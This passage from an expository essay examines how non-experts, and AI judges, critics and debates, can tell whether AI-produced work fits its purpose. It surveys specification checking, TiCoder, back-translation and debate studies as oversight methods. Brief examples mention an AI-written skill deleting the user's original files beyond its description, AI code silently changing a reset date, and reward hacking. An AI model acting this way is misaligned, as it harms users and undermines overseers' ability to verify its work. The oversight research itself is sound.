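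The argument also requires less of clients than it seems to. Wentworth wants them to have some idea of what they need, what to ask and what is possible, which mostly means understanding the question. The client in the sketch needed to know what "perpendicular" means, but not how to draw. A flat sheet has room for two mutually perpendicular directions, and each further dimension adds one. A literal-minded expert could therefore have described seven perpendicular lines in seven-dimensional space, which would have been correct, apart from the ink, but no use to the client.

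### What a client can recognize

The obvious reply is that people regularly and successfully outsource work they couldn't do themselves. Most office jobs depend on it, and no single person could design a modern phone or airliner.

Wentworth answers that in most of the successful cases, the client could have done the work, only wanted to impress other non-experts, or was buying something standard, such as a simple will. Standard work also has experts who monitor each other. Patients are easily fooled by placebos, for example, but other doctors have at least some idea of what should work.

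This covers a lot of ordinary life, but not the Moon landing. President Kennedy didn't need to understand rocketry to see whether astronauts had reached the Moon and come home. A business person who knew nothing about electronics could have offered a prize for a phone that plays music and browses the internet, and recognized the winner. A working vaccine is harder to recognize, but a trial can show whether it works. Louis XV, who died of smallpox, could not have bought a vaccine this way, because his doctors had no standard method for testing treatments.

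An intermediate case is Wentworth's uncle, who works with septic systems and paid a programmer to write a basic customer-tracking app. The app was slow and full of bugs, and the uncle didn't need to know how to program to see that it fit his needs poorly. But he couldn't fix it, couldn't tell which programmers were competent, and probably didn't realize how much better it could have been.

The reply therefore applies to work whose failures the client will notice in use, while Wentworth's argument applies to work where the client can't tell a good output from a misfit. For example, a water treatment plant looks the same to the client with or without corrosion control. Computer scientists can prove that checking a solution is sometimes much easier than finding one, but their proofs start from an exactly specified problem, and the client usually struggles to specify the problem.

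A later review of Wentworth's essay objects that it is easier to understand an idea than to invent it. If that were false, someone who had solved a hard problem could no more convince others than someone with a wrong solution could. The objection is sound, but a judge who relies on it still has to understand the idea, whereas the Moon landing example makes understanding look unnecessary. The review also describes a hypothetical AI system trained to explain its answers as helpfully as possible, and raises the question of how non-experts would know that the training still worked on problems they can't check.

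### Numbers, experiments and arguments

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful than Wentworth about having AI do alignment research, though more so for some kinds than others. He sorts intellectual work by how people can evaluate it. The last column adds what each way of evaluating seems to require of the judge.

| Kind of work | How people evaluate it | Example | What the judge has to understand |
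|---|---|---|---|
| Raising a number | They check whether the number improved | Reducing a model's error in predicting text | Whether the number is the right one |
| Normal science | They run experiments, test predictions and check the mathematics | Biology, or experiments on how training changes a model's behaviour | What the experiments measure |
| Conceptual work | They think about it and argue | Philosophy, long-range forecasting, overall safety strategies | The argument itself |

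The sorting depends on how people can check the work, regardless of how original it is. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but it made predictions that others could test, so it belongs with normal science. Work can also change category. Until researchers had models capable enough to experiment on, they could do little more than argue about whether AI systems might deceive their trainers.

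When answers are judged by a number, someone has to understand the question once, when they choose the number. After that, a program can do the judging. The hospitals that selected patients by predicted cost had a good program, but predicted cost was the wrong number to use.

In normal science, an experiment can correct a judge who has misunderstood the theory, but someone still has to know what the experiment measures. One critic of Carlsmith's sorting looked up how long neurotransmitters, the chemicals that nerve cells use to signal, take to be reabsorbed after release. Some sources implied about 1 millisecond and others about 10. Repeating the experiments would confirm both figures. According to the critic, the shorter figure is the time the chemicals take to leave the gap between the cells, not the time they take to be reabsorbed.

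Carlsmith replied, correctly, that experiments can test this explanation once somebody proposes it, but somebody still has to propose it. The critic added that a person can usually check an AI system's report that a particular idea is missing, but can't check a report that nothing is missing. So even in experimental fields, a judge may need to understand a result well enough to suspect an omission.

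Conceptual work can't be tested by experiment, so the only way to check it is to follow the argument. Carlsmith thinks people have a poor record of doing this, since disagreements in philosophy and politics last much longer than most in the sciences. He hopes AI systems can do a great deal of experimental alignment research first, and that people can use the results to evaluate conceptual work better. Until then, if an AI system proposes a new account of what makes an action safe, whoever judges the account will need to understand it.

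### Adequate for what, and for whom?

Philosophers of science have a similar dispute about what makes a scientific model good. Models leave things out and simplify the rest, so scientists usually know from the start that a model is partly false. Parker (2020) argues in *Model Evaluation* that scientists should ask whether a model is *adequate for a purpose*.

Parker defines a model's adequacy for a purpose in two ways. A model is adequate in a particular instance if using it there achieves the purpose. It is adequate for a type of use if using it in cases of that type is very likely to achieve the purpose. A type of use includes the users, their method and the circumstances. A set of equations can be extremely accurate and still fail as an explanation because it is too complex for its users to see what matters.

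According to *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022), climate scientists have applied this idea by giving some recent models less weight, or leaving them out, when estimating future warming but not when estimating some other variables.

On this view, the evaluator has to understand the purpose and what would count as achieving it. Parker warns that this may take a lot of thought, because people often state purposes ambiguously. The evaluator can then look at how the model performs or how it is built.

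Sometimes an evaluator can judge fit from one fact about how a model is built. Some climate models represent the ocean as a slab with no internal movement. An evaluator who learns this can be very confident that such a model won't show how ocean currents will respond to greenhouse gases, however well it has done at other tasks. The evaluator doesn't have to read the code, and this fact is more informative than any record of past success would have been.

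Performance tests also call for some knowledge of how a model works. Engineers can check a forecast of tomorrow's wind power by waiting a day. But they don't want to wait for a nuclear accident to check a model of how radioactive material would spread, so they test it on other materials in other places. If those places are flat and the reactor is surrounded by hills, success there is only weak evidence that the model would be right about the reactor. Engineers need to know that terrain affects how material spreads to recognize this.

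Parker discusses a Dutch team whose model compares water policies for the Rhine delta up to the end of this century. The team checked that the model correctly showed when key lakes had passed damaging water levels, and asked experts and local stakeholders whether it responded plausibly to changes such as altered dikes. The model also had to run quickly, because the team wanted to explore many policies within five years. A slower model that represented the water more accurately might have been less useful to them.

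The approach is harder to apply when the people who produce something don't know who will use it. In *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, Wallis (2026) argues that adequacy for purpose can be a poor test when the people who generate data are separate from those who use it, and gives an example from research on microbes. An AI system that prepares a data set for whoever may need it later is in a similar position, since there is no single purpose to judge the data set by.

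### What opacity does and doesn't hide

Parker's evaluators need some facts about how a model works but rarely all of them. Sullivan goes further in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, arguing that scientists can learn about the world from a neural network without knowing how it works in detail, and that they are limited mainly by *link uncertainty*, a lack of evidence connecting the model to what it is supposed to be about.

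Her simplest example is a checkerboard model by the economist Thomas Schelling. He placed two types of coin on the board and moved any coin if fewer than 30% of its neighbours were of its own type. The board ended up segregated, even though the rule required only a modest share of similar neighbours. This explains how a city could become segregated without institutional racism. Knowing the path of every coin wouldn't tell us whether any real city did, because that depends on people's preferences. Researchers found limited supporting evidence only years later, by studying real residents.

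Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque.

| What the network predicts | From what | Evidence for the link |
|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer | Photographs of moles | Strong: doctors already know that a mole's appearance indicates cancer |
| 78 medical conditions | Patients' medical records | Mixed: the network may partly track doctors' decisions to order tests |
| Sexual orientation | Photographs from dating sites | Very weak as evidence about biology: the network partly tracks grooming and photo conventions |

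Given five photographs of each person, the last network could tell which of two people identified as gay with 91% accuracy for men and 83% for women. Its makers took this to support a theory that hormones before birth influence both facial features and sexual orientation. Sullivan argues that the result can't support the theory, because grooming has nothing to do with those hormones. The network was correct when judged by how people described themselves, but it did not serve to test a biological theory.

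Since all three networks are equally opaque and scientists can learn very different amounts from them, opacity can't explain the difference. This part of the argument is convincing. But looking inside a network may still help researchers discover that a link is weak. Sullivan mentions a network that was supposed to distinguish wolves from dogs but relied on snow in the background. Researchers can find this out with a *saliency map*, which highlights the parts of an image that influenced the result.

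Sullivan accepts that someone who knows only a model's inputs and outputs can learn very little from it. In a later restatement, Sullivan writes that the higher-level features a model relies on are what matter, rather than its inner details. A judge would then need to know that the network relies on snow, but not which of its millions of numerical weights make it do so.

Critics answer that this works for a modest kind of understanding but not for explaining why something happens. Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, examines the comparison with simple models such as Schelling's and discusses machine-learning models as phenomenological models, which describe patterns but not what produces them. Sullivan has also qualified her position, arguing in *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models* that when a mistaken conclusion could do more harm, scientists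 need both better outside evidence for a model and more transparency about its workings.

### Three things a judge might understand

In these arguments, "understanding" can mean understanding the question, understanding the answer, or *understanding the consequences* (knowing what will happen if someone uses the output). A judge can have some of these kinds of understanding without the others.

For the town's treatment plant, understanding the question means knowing that people will drink the water at their taps, so it has to be safe there and not just when it leaves the plant. Understanding the consequences means knowing that the water can dissolve lead from old pipes. Understanding the answer means knowing how the treatment process works, including the chemistry of each stage. An engineer who knew about the pipes could reject the design without knowing that chemistry, and even an expert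 in it might never think of the pipes.

Someone who understands only the question can spot many answers that don't fit it. A programmer who runs the empty-list program once will see that the items are gone. Mathematicians could object to the external force in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof without reading the argument, which is more than 160 pages long, because the force was in the statement of the result. But even in mathematics, looking briefly at the answer can help, as it did when proofs of Erdős problems were surprisingly easy.

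Recognizing other misfits requires knowing the consequences of following the advice. Anna, who asked when to sell her condo, knew she wanted to pay less tax but didn't know that a delay could cost her the tax break. A tax adviser would have noticed the missing warning without knowing how the AI system had produced its advice.

Different people can also have the three kinds of understanding, provided they ask about each other's part, which Kimball's geneticist and statistician failed to do.

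### When the workings give the misfit away

The best case for looking inside a model comes from medicine. In the mid-1990s, researchers built several models to predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk. A neural network was the most accurate. Another method produced rules that people could read, one of which was that patients with asthma had a *lower* risk of dying.

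Caruana (2017) explains that the pattern was real. Pneumonia patients with asthma died less often because they tended to seek help sooner and because doctors, who considered them to be at very high risk, treated them aggressively and often sent them to intensive care. The neural network had probably learned the same pattern, so a hospital that used it to decide whom to admit might have sent home the patients who most needed care. The team chose a simpler and less accurate model instead.

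Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 10% of pneumonia patients die. Among those who also have asthma, 20% would die with ordinary care, but 5% die with the intensive care the hospital gives them. A model that predicts a 5% death rate for patients with asthma is right, and more records from the same hospital would confirm it, because the patients in those records also received intensive care. The prediction stops being true when the hospital acts on it and withholds that care.

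The same model can fit another purpose. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calls it a good model for health insurers but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to make treatment decisions. An insurer wants to know what will happen to patients who receive the usual care, which is what the model predicts.

*Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports that a newer kind of readable model showed the same pattern for patients with a history of chest pain or heart disease. The researchers believe the 1990s network had learned this too, but nobody knew because the rule-based method had found no rules about those conditions.

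Someone who suspects a problem with asthma can test the neural network without inspecting its weights, by giving it two descriptions of a patient that differ only in asthma and comparing the predictions. But they have to think of trying it. Checking 40 yes-or-no features one at a time takes 40 comparisons, but there are 780 pairs and 9,880 sets of three. Someone would also have to recognize that a result made no medical sense. The readable model gave the doctors a short list to look at, and they used their medical knowledge to judge it.

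Someone who knew how the data arose could also have predicted this type of misfit without seeing either model, by realizing that every patient in the records had already received treatment. They might not have predicted that asthma would be the example.

In a smaller case, AI-written code locked a user's password by editing a system file, but it also changed the reset date. A test of whether the password was locked would have passed. Someone who compared the file before and after might have spotted the changed date, but a reader who knew the file format would have seen the problem in the code straight away. In all of these examples, judges can tell which consequences to check by understanding how the work operates.

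Sometimes, however, the reasoning behind an answer is part of what the person wants. Parker notes that a scientist's goal may be to predict an event for roughly the right reasons. A court that must justify its decisions can't use a correct verdict without reasons, and mathematicians often want a proof because of the ideas in it. Nobody can judge whether an answer serves these purposes without understanding at least some of it.

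### When the answer changes the question

An answer can fit its question exactly even if nobody understands why it works. The Jacobian conjecture, as Terence Tao states it in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), is about maps that use polynomials to turn one list of *n* complex numbers into another. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches volume near each point. The conjecture is that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first.

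On 20 July 2026, Levent Alpöge announced a three-dimensional map that is a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) verified it with a proof checker in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, an entry dated the same day. They report that Alpöge's announcement credits the AI system Claude Fable with work leading to the map. Checking such a map takes little insight. One can compute its Jacobian determinant and confirm that two different points land in the same place, so the map has no inverse.

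The AI system gave no explanation for its answer. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen found simple properties that explain which combinations of variables appear in the map, but why those combinations have the coefficients they do is still an open problem. This doesn't cast doubt on the answer, but mathematicians might next want to know what extra condition would rule out such maps, and it is hard to guess a good condition without knowing what makes this map work.

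In conceptual work, understanding the answer can show that the question was wrong. Suppose a company training a chatbot asks an AI system for a definition of deception that covers every false statement the chatbot makes on purpose. The system supplies a precise definition that does this. While working through it, someone at the company notices that it depends entirely on whether each sentence is false. A chatbot could avoid deception as defined and still mislead customers by choosing which true sentences to say. The company now sees that it should have asked for a definition based on whether customers are led to believe something false.

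Nobody at the company understood the question well enough to reject the definition until they had read it. They came to understand the question by understanding the answer, so they couldn't have written a better criterion first and left the rest to a checker. Philosophers often make progress this way, and Kimball's statisticians would probably have recognized it too.

The company could have partly avoided the problem by asking what the definition permits and looking at examples, such as a salesperson who truthfully says that a car has never been in an accident but doesn't mention that it was in a flood. Most people can judge that example without understanding the definition. So here too, people can judge the consequences instead of the workings, but somebody has to pick the right example, and the person who studied the definition knew where to look for one.

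### How much is enough?

There is a good argument for requiring judges to understand very little of an answer. Unless the purpose includes the reasons for an answer, fit depends on what the answer does for people, so two designs with the same effects fit equally well even if they work differently. How a design works is only evidence of its effects, and a fair trial is usually better evidence. In medicine, many treatments with plausible mechanisms have failed. People who accepted only work they could follow would also lose much of what makes a superhuman system worth using, including counterexamples that nobody can yet explain.

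The opposing argument is that a judge may need to understand the work to find out what its effects are. A trial measures only the outcomes that somebody chose to measure. Past failures suggest most of those outcomes when the work is familiar, but when it is new, knowing roughly how it works may be the only guide to what could go wrong. Some trials are also too slow to run, and others are too dangerous, such as testing the pneumonia model by sending asthmatic patients home.

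Both arguments can be right, because one is about what makes an output fit and the other is about how people can tell whether it fits. The second matters more as work becomes newer, harder to reverse and more dependent on argument. Wentworth's example, a plan for controlling a system much more capable than people, has all three features, so it is one of the hardest cases and a poor guide to ordinary office work. In both settings, someone still has to understand the question, if only to decide what a trial should measure.

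Where the workings do matter, a judge rarely needs to know all of them. The council can judge the proposal to clean the town's river with an engineered microbe without knowing which enzymes break down the pollution. But it does need to know that the microbe multiplies, because the town couldn't remove a living population from the river the way it could shut down a treatment plant.

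## Can tools and other AI systems judge fit for us?

The council could ask a second AI system what the engineered microbe would do in the river and whether the town should accept it. People who delegate work will want to delegate some of the judging too. The methods for this are most developed in software, where a tool can at least run a program and record what it does.

### Measuring a specification

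AI writes code faster than people can read it, so *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) proposes that AI should also help programmers state what the code should do. *Intent formalization* means automatically translating an informal request into specifications that a computer can check. The simplest is a test, which gives the right output for one input. A contract is a rule that every output must obey. Some special-purpose languages let people specify a program fully enough for software to generate it from the specification.

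A tool can then check the program against the specification, but it can't check the specification against what the user had in mind. Lahiri concludes that there is "no oracle for specification correctness other than the user", where an oracle is a source that always gives the right answer. This is nearly right about the user's intent, although users are sometimes unsure what they meant. But users can also be wrong about whether a specification serves their purpose. The council, for example, could sincerely approve one that says nothing about lead pipes.

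To avoid asking the user about everything, Lahiri suggests measuring a specification against a few tests. A specification is *sound* if it accepts the right output in every test, and *complete* if it also rejects wrong outputs. To measure completeness, a tool alters the right outputs and calculates

completeness = (altered outputs the specification rejects) / (all altered outputs)

Suppose a user wants a program to "remove duplicates" from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The result could be 1, 2, 3, 4, which keeps one copy of each number, or 1, 3, 4, which drops every repeated number. If the user means the second, Lahiri offers two rules for this reading: every number in the output must appear exactly once in the input, and every number that appears exactly once in the input must be in the output. The table compares these rules with a specification for the other reading.

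| Output | "One copy of each number" | Lahiri's two rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 4 (right) | Rejects | Accept |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 (wrong) | Accepts | Reject |
| 1, 3 (wrong) | Rejects | Reject |
| 1, 1, 3, 4 (wrong) | Rejects | Accept |

The first specification is unsound because it rejects the output the user wants. Lahiri's rules are sound, but they reject only two of the three wrong outputs, so their completeness here is 2/3. They allow repeats in the output, so a program meant to remove duplicates could add some and still pass.

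Experts miss gaps like this too. GPT-4 wrote a specification for a program that finds the common elements of two lists, and the researchers who reviewed it labelled it strong. It required everything in the result to be in both lists and nothing to appear twice, but it didn't require the result to include all the common elements. An empty list would therefore have passed, as in the sorting example. Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, tested the specification on the lists 3, 4, 5, 6 and 5, 7, 4, 10. It accepted 4 alone and 5 alone as well as the correct answer, 4 and 5, and its completeness was only 0.6.

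Lahiri's tool checked 64 specifications and found at least two more that the reviewers had rated too highly. It also exposed mistakes in the tests, including one test that gave the cube of 5 as 25. The tests represent what the user wants, so somebody has to check that they are correct and cover the right cases. If no test list contained a repeated number, both readings of "remove duplicates" would look equally good.

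### Asking about the cases where programs differ

Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation*, built a tool called TiCoder that looks for the cases worth asking about. A language model writes several candidate programs for a request, along with several possible tests. TiCoder runs every test on every program and gives each test a score:

score = (size of the smaller group) / (size of the larger group)

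A test divides the programs into those that pass it and those that fail it. TiCoder shows the user the highest-scoring test and asks whether it is right. It then discards the programs that conflict with the user's answer, and can repeat the process with another test.

Suppose six of ten candidate programs keep one copy of each number and four remove every copy of any number that repeats. A test on the list 1, 3, 4 scores zero because all ten programs return the same output. A test on 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 scores 4/6, and either answer eliminates at least four programs.

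Fifteen people tried TiCoder on three small programming tasks. In each task they had to find the one correct program among five, or say that there was none. Without TiCoder they succeeded 40% of the time. When they first judged two tests as right or wrong, they succeeded 84% of the time (p = 0.001) and reported less mental effort. In a version where they had to supply the right output themselves, they succeeded 64% of the time, which was not a significant improvement.

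One task was to find the smallest number missing from a list, counting from 0. Participants who saw the list 1, 2, 4, 6 with the proposed answer 0 all agreed with it. When participants had to supply the answer themselves, half wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might also have accepted 3 if TiCoder had proposed it. A single wrong answer makes TiCoder throw away every correct program.

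Lahiri describes the participants as professional developers, but the study lists six from industry and nine from academia. The experimenters also made sure that everyone understood the tasks. The result is therefore good but small-scale evidence that concrete cases help people recognize a program that does what they mean. It provides little evidence about people who have asked for the wrong thing.

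In a larger test, a program that always answered correctly replaced the user. On one benchmark, a single question raised GPT-4-32k's share of correct first choices from 67% to 82%, and four more raised it only to 84%.

TiCoder can miss a misunderstanding that all the candidates share. All six models in the Ansible study copied the file from the wrong machine. If the candidates had come from those models, a test of which machine held the original would have scored zero, leaving TiCoder no basis for asking about it.

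### Translating the specification back

Someone could instead compare the specification with the request directly. *AuXSpec* (2026) describes 300 test problems, 14 of which turned out to have wrong specifications. For nine of them, researchers had proved that an executable version agreed with the formal statement, but both were wrong in the same way, and only a human reviewer noticed. The reviewer missed two other errors, which were found during attempts at a proof.

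Using a better model to write the specifications may not solve this. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) reports that stronger models wrote more specifications that a checker would accept, but not necessarily more that matched the requirements. In samples of 50 from tasks with a faulty program, people judged 14 of GPT-5.4-mini's specifications and 15 of GPT-5.5's to be correct.

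Human review is slow, and a model can do the comparison in seconds. The obvious way is to show it the request and the specification together. Amster and colleagues argue that this gives the answer away: once the model has seen a request to sort a list, it is inclined to find sorting in the specification whether or not it is there. Their tool, claimcheck, therefore splits the job in two:

1. One model receives only the formal specification and restates it in plain English, without seeing the request. This is called *back-translation*.
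2. Another model compares the restatement with the request, without seeing the specification. It decides whether they promise the same thing and names any difference.

In one case the request was for a program that removes the first element of a list. The specification looked right but had one wrong index. The first model wrote that the result contained every element except the last, and the second model pointed out that the request was to remove the first element.

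The benchmark has 3,234 pairs of requests and formal statements, in Dafny and three languages for mathematical proofs. Most of the mismatched pairs come from editing a matching pair, for instance by negating a theorem or shifting a number. A model could do well just by spotting edits, so Amster and colleagues also rewrote some statements in ways that preserve their meaning, such as adding a double negation. These rewrites make up 1,029 of the 1,854 matching pairs.

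The score is the average of the share of matching pairs that the judge accepts and the share of faulty pairs that it rejects. A judge that approved everything would get 50%.

| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model sees both texts | 79.7% | 81.5% | 79.6% | 84.0% |
| The same, with a list of harmless rewrites and common faults | 83.2% | 85.3% | 83.0% | 88.9% |
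| claimcheck, but the judge also sees the specification | 84.8% | 87.2% | 83.5% | 91.7% |
| claimcheck | 87.9% | 91.3% | 88.0% | 93.1% |

The fairest comparison is with the second row, because claimcheck's judge has the same list. Most of the remaining gain comes from fewer false alarms. In Lean, claimcheck caught a smaller share of the faulty pairs, 88.4% compared with 95.9%, which is a poor tradeoff for someone mainly worried about missing a misfit.

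When an experiment showed the request to the first model too, the share of faulty pairs that claimcheck caught fell by 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points. This is the clearest evidence for hiding the request from that model. A model that sees the request tends to echo it in its restatement, so a near miss looks like a match.

Stronger judges gain less from the procedure. Amster and colleagues compared several judges using the version in which the judge also sees the specification. GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the weaker judges, gained 19 to 25 points over a single call. Gemini 3.7 Flash gained at most 4 points, and its scores were within a point of those from a single call with the list. With a single call and no list, Gemini beat the table's claimcheck scores in three of the four languages, so choosing a better judge can matter more than adding back-translation. An earlier study they cite found that back-translation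 did worse than direct comparison, scoring 0.65 against 0.85 on a measure of accuracy.

The benchmark may understate the differences between methods. Its statements are short, and in Isabelle and Rocq most of the faulty ones mean the opposite of what was requested, which is easy to notice.

A more basic limit is that claimcheck compares two texts. The request "Sort a list" doesn't include the requirement that every item be kept, so the judge needs background knowledge that sorting preserves the items. A capable model has that knowledge, and can catch many cases where a specification omits something any requester would take for granted. But if the council requests the cheapest plant that supplies ten million litres a day, and the specification requires exactly that, the two texts match even though the water may be undrinkable.

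### Instructions in plain English

Most work has no formal specification, but hiding the request can still help. *SkillSpec* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to "skills", which are packages of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, for AI agents. For each step, its tool works out what the step should do from the surrounding description, with the step itself hidden. It also works out what the step actually does, in several readings with more or less of the description hidden, and then looks for differences among all the readings.

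One skill for making audiobooks was supposed to join several audio files into one. It did, but then it deleted all the original files, a step that wasn't in its description. The skill would have passed a test that only checked for the combined audiobook.

From the tool's reports on 515 real skills, people confirmed 763 defects by hand, in 239 of the skills. They confirmed 67% of the reports about code but only 55% of those about written instructions, and nobody knows how many defects the tool missed. Zhang and colleagues also warn against hiding too much context, since a reader without it fills the gaps with guesses. They assume that a skill's description states what its user really wants, so the tool has the same limit as claimcheck.

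### Critics and debates

When no description is detailed enough to compare with the output, a second AI system can look for objections. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a weaker model judge a stronger model's answers to programming and logic problems. In some trials the judge received input only from the model that wrote the answer, and in others it also received a critic's verdict on the answer and the reasons for it. Adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five model pairings, mainly because the judge endorsed fewer wrong answers. It made no difference in the other two. A single critique worked about as well as a longer debate with rebuttals.

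The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked its objections. In the two pairings where the critic didn't help, the judge tended to summarize the objections instead of checking them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but checking objections is sensible advice for human judges too. An objection like "this fails when the list is empty" is useful because someone can test it.

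An objection about an omission can be just as concrete. A critic could tell the council that the design doesn't cover how the water will affect old pipes, and the council could then ask an engineer. Elasky and colleagues didn't test anything like this, and they call the extension to less easily checked work a hypothesis. They cite earlier experiments in which AI critiques helped people find flaws in summaries, although the critics also invented some problems. Those experiments come closer to fit, because a summary can be accurate and still leave out what the reader needed.

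Debate has had more tests with people. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked non-experts to choose between a true and a false statement about little-known science and technology. Participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue opposite sides. It did not rise when a single model argued for one of the statements. Debate helped, but it left people only a little more accurate than a coin toss, though groups reached 65.3% when their votes were weighted by confidence. Results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could have been chance.

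These were factual questions with one right answer, and neither experiment tested whether an answer served the purpose of the person who wanted it. In a debate about that, unlike in these experiments, the judge would hold some of the evidence. Carro and colleagues cite the nearest result, in which another team found that training models through debate reduced reward hacking compared with ordinary AI feedback. This is encouraging because reward hacking is a kind of misfit, but the result concerns how a model learns, and a requester judging a finished output needs a different kind of help.

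### Judges with the same blind spots

A second opinion is most useful when the second judge could have disagreed. *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (Maji, 2026) describes a test in which one model turned the entry requirements of clinical trials into a formal rule and another wrote a program to apply them. Maji then checked whether the program obeyed the rule. At first both models worked from the same list of facts extracted by software, and 50 of 52 programs passed on the first attempt. Passing was nearly automatic, because neither model saw any requirement that was missing from the list.

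When two copies of GPT-4.1 mini each read the original text instead, they agreed on 59.3% of the documents. Some of the disagreement came from the instructions, which told one copy to read literally and the other to infer what the text implied. The lower figure is still more useful, because the disagreements show which documents a person should check. A newer pair of models agreed 34.4% of the time, so more capable models won't necessarily converge on one reading.

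Having AI systems read separately doesn't guarantee that their mistakes will be independent. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, note that AI systems often share weights, training data and training methods, which makes their mistakes more alike than those of different people. They also expect AI systems to make mistakes that don't resemble human ones. People may be bad at spotting these mistakes, and other AI systems may share them. In Arbel and Hoffman's experiment, for example, all six models missed the same five contracts.

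The council should work better if it combines models from different developers with an engineer and someone who lives downstream. These judges would still share some blind spots, but probably fewer than six copies of one model would.

### When the requester can't weigh the answer

All of these methods eventually show something to a person. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), Kaufman, Murali and two colleagues tested how well 86 programmers could judge AI-written assertions, which are one-line rules about what a short program should return. Participants recognized 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. More experienced programmers did no better.

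The largest gap was on another "common elements" problem, where 92% of participants who saw the correct assertion recognized it as correct, but only 10% of those who saw the incorrect one noticed anything wrong. The incorrect assertion was unsound in Lahiri's terms because it required two 1s for the lists 1, 1, 2 and 1, 4, when the program should return only one.

Plain-English explanations did not improve people's accuracy overall. People were less accurate with incomplete explanations than with exact ones, and more confident than with no explanation. This is a concern for Councilman and colleagues' tool, which restates a request in a formal language that reads almost like English and relies on the user to confirm that the restatement is right. Users may approve a wrong restatement because it sounds familiar.

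TiCoder's users did much better, perhaps because they saw what would happen in a particular case. In interviews with ten more programmers, Kaufman and Murali's team found that people mostly looked for a counterexample after they suspected a mistake. TiCoder shows users a revealing case before they suspect anything. The two studies used different tasks, and TiCoder also narrowed the choice of programs, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. Even so, the studies suggest that a summary for a requester should describe consequences and leave out most of the workings. The council would learn more from "lead could enter the water in houses built before the pipes were replaced" than from a paragraph on water chemistry.

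Even a good AI critique can narrow people's thinking. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a pilot in which four people rated a research paper after reading the same AI critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. A single paper is very little evidence, but if the critique did pull the ratings together, they should count as fewer than four independent opinions. A requester can guard against this by writing down their own view before reading the critique.

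### Who checks the judge?

An AI judge of fit has to interpret what the requester meant. If the requester can't tell whether the first system interpreted the request correctly, they may not be able to tell whether the judge did either. A third system could check the judge, but someone would then have to check the third system, so adding more checkers doesn't seem to solve the requester's problem.

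But each judge only has to turn a hard judgement into one the requester can make. Many people couldn't tell how a long program treats duplicates by reading it, but they could say whether it should turn 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 into 1, 3, 4. The chain of judges ends with the requester, who doesn't have to work out their own intent from a written request. Similarly, the council can't evaluate the chemistry of a treatment plant, but it can decide whether to spend $1 million to keep lead out of the water.

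The steps don't have to be perfect either. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) bases its guarantees on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. If these rates are, say, 20% and 10%, a false claim survives one check at most 30% of the time and three independent checks at most 2.7% of the time. If all three checks share a blind spot, a false claim could still survive them 30% of the time, and a problem that no check looks for will always survive.

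The reply also depends on how the easy question connects to the hard one. TiCoder runs the programs, so the user's answer does rule some of them out. When the council reads a summary of consequences, the connection is an AI system's claim that the design has those consequences and no other important ones. Critics and debates can help check whether the design has those consequences, and so can laboratory tests, since whether the water dissolves lead is a question of fact. The regress is less worrying for this part of the claim because the evidence doesn't depend on how anyone reads the request.

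It is harder to tell whether the summary has left out something important. Bowkis and colleagues add that even when every small answer is right, someone has to combine them, and that methods such as debate have no good way to do this when the answers rest on shared assumptions.

Lahiri's measure of completeness suggests a partial remedy for omissions. A critic could invent outcomes that satisfy the wording of a request and ask whether the requester would accept them. For example, it could ask the council whether it would accept water that is safe at the plant but not at the tap, or a supply that fails in a severe drought. If the council says no, it can add the missing condition to its request. If it has to discuss the answer first, the critic has found a question the council hasn't settled. The experiments above didn't try this with plain-English requests, and a critic can only invent outcomes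 from what it knows. It could easily think of the lead pipes, because engineers have written about corrosion for decades. For a microbe that nobody has released before, the critic may have no better idea of what to ask than the system that designed the microbe.
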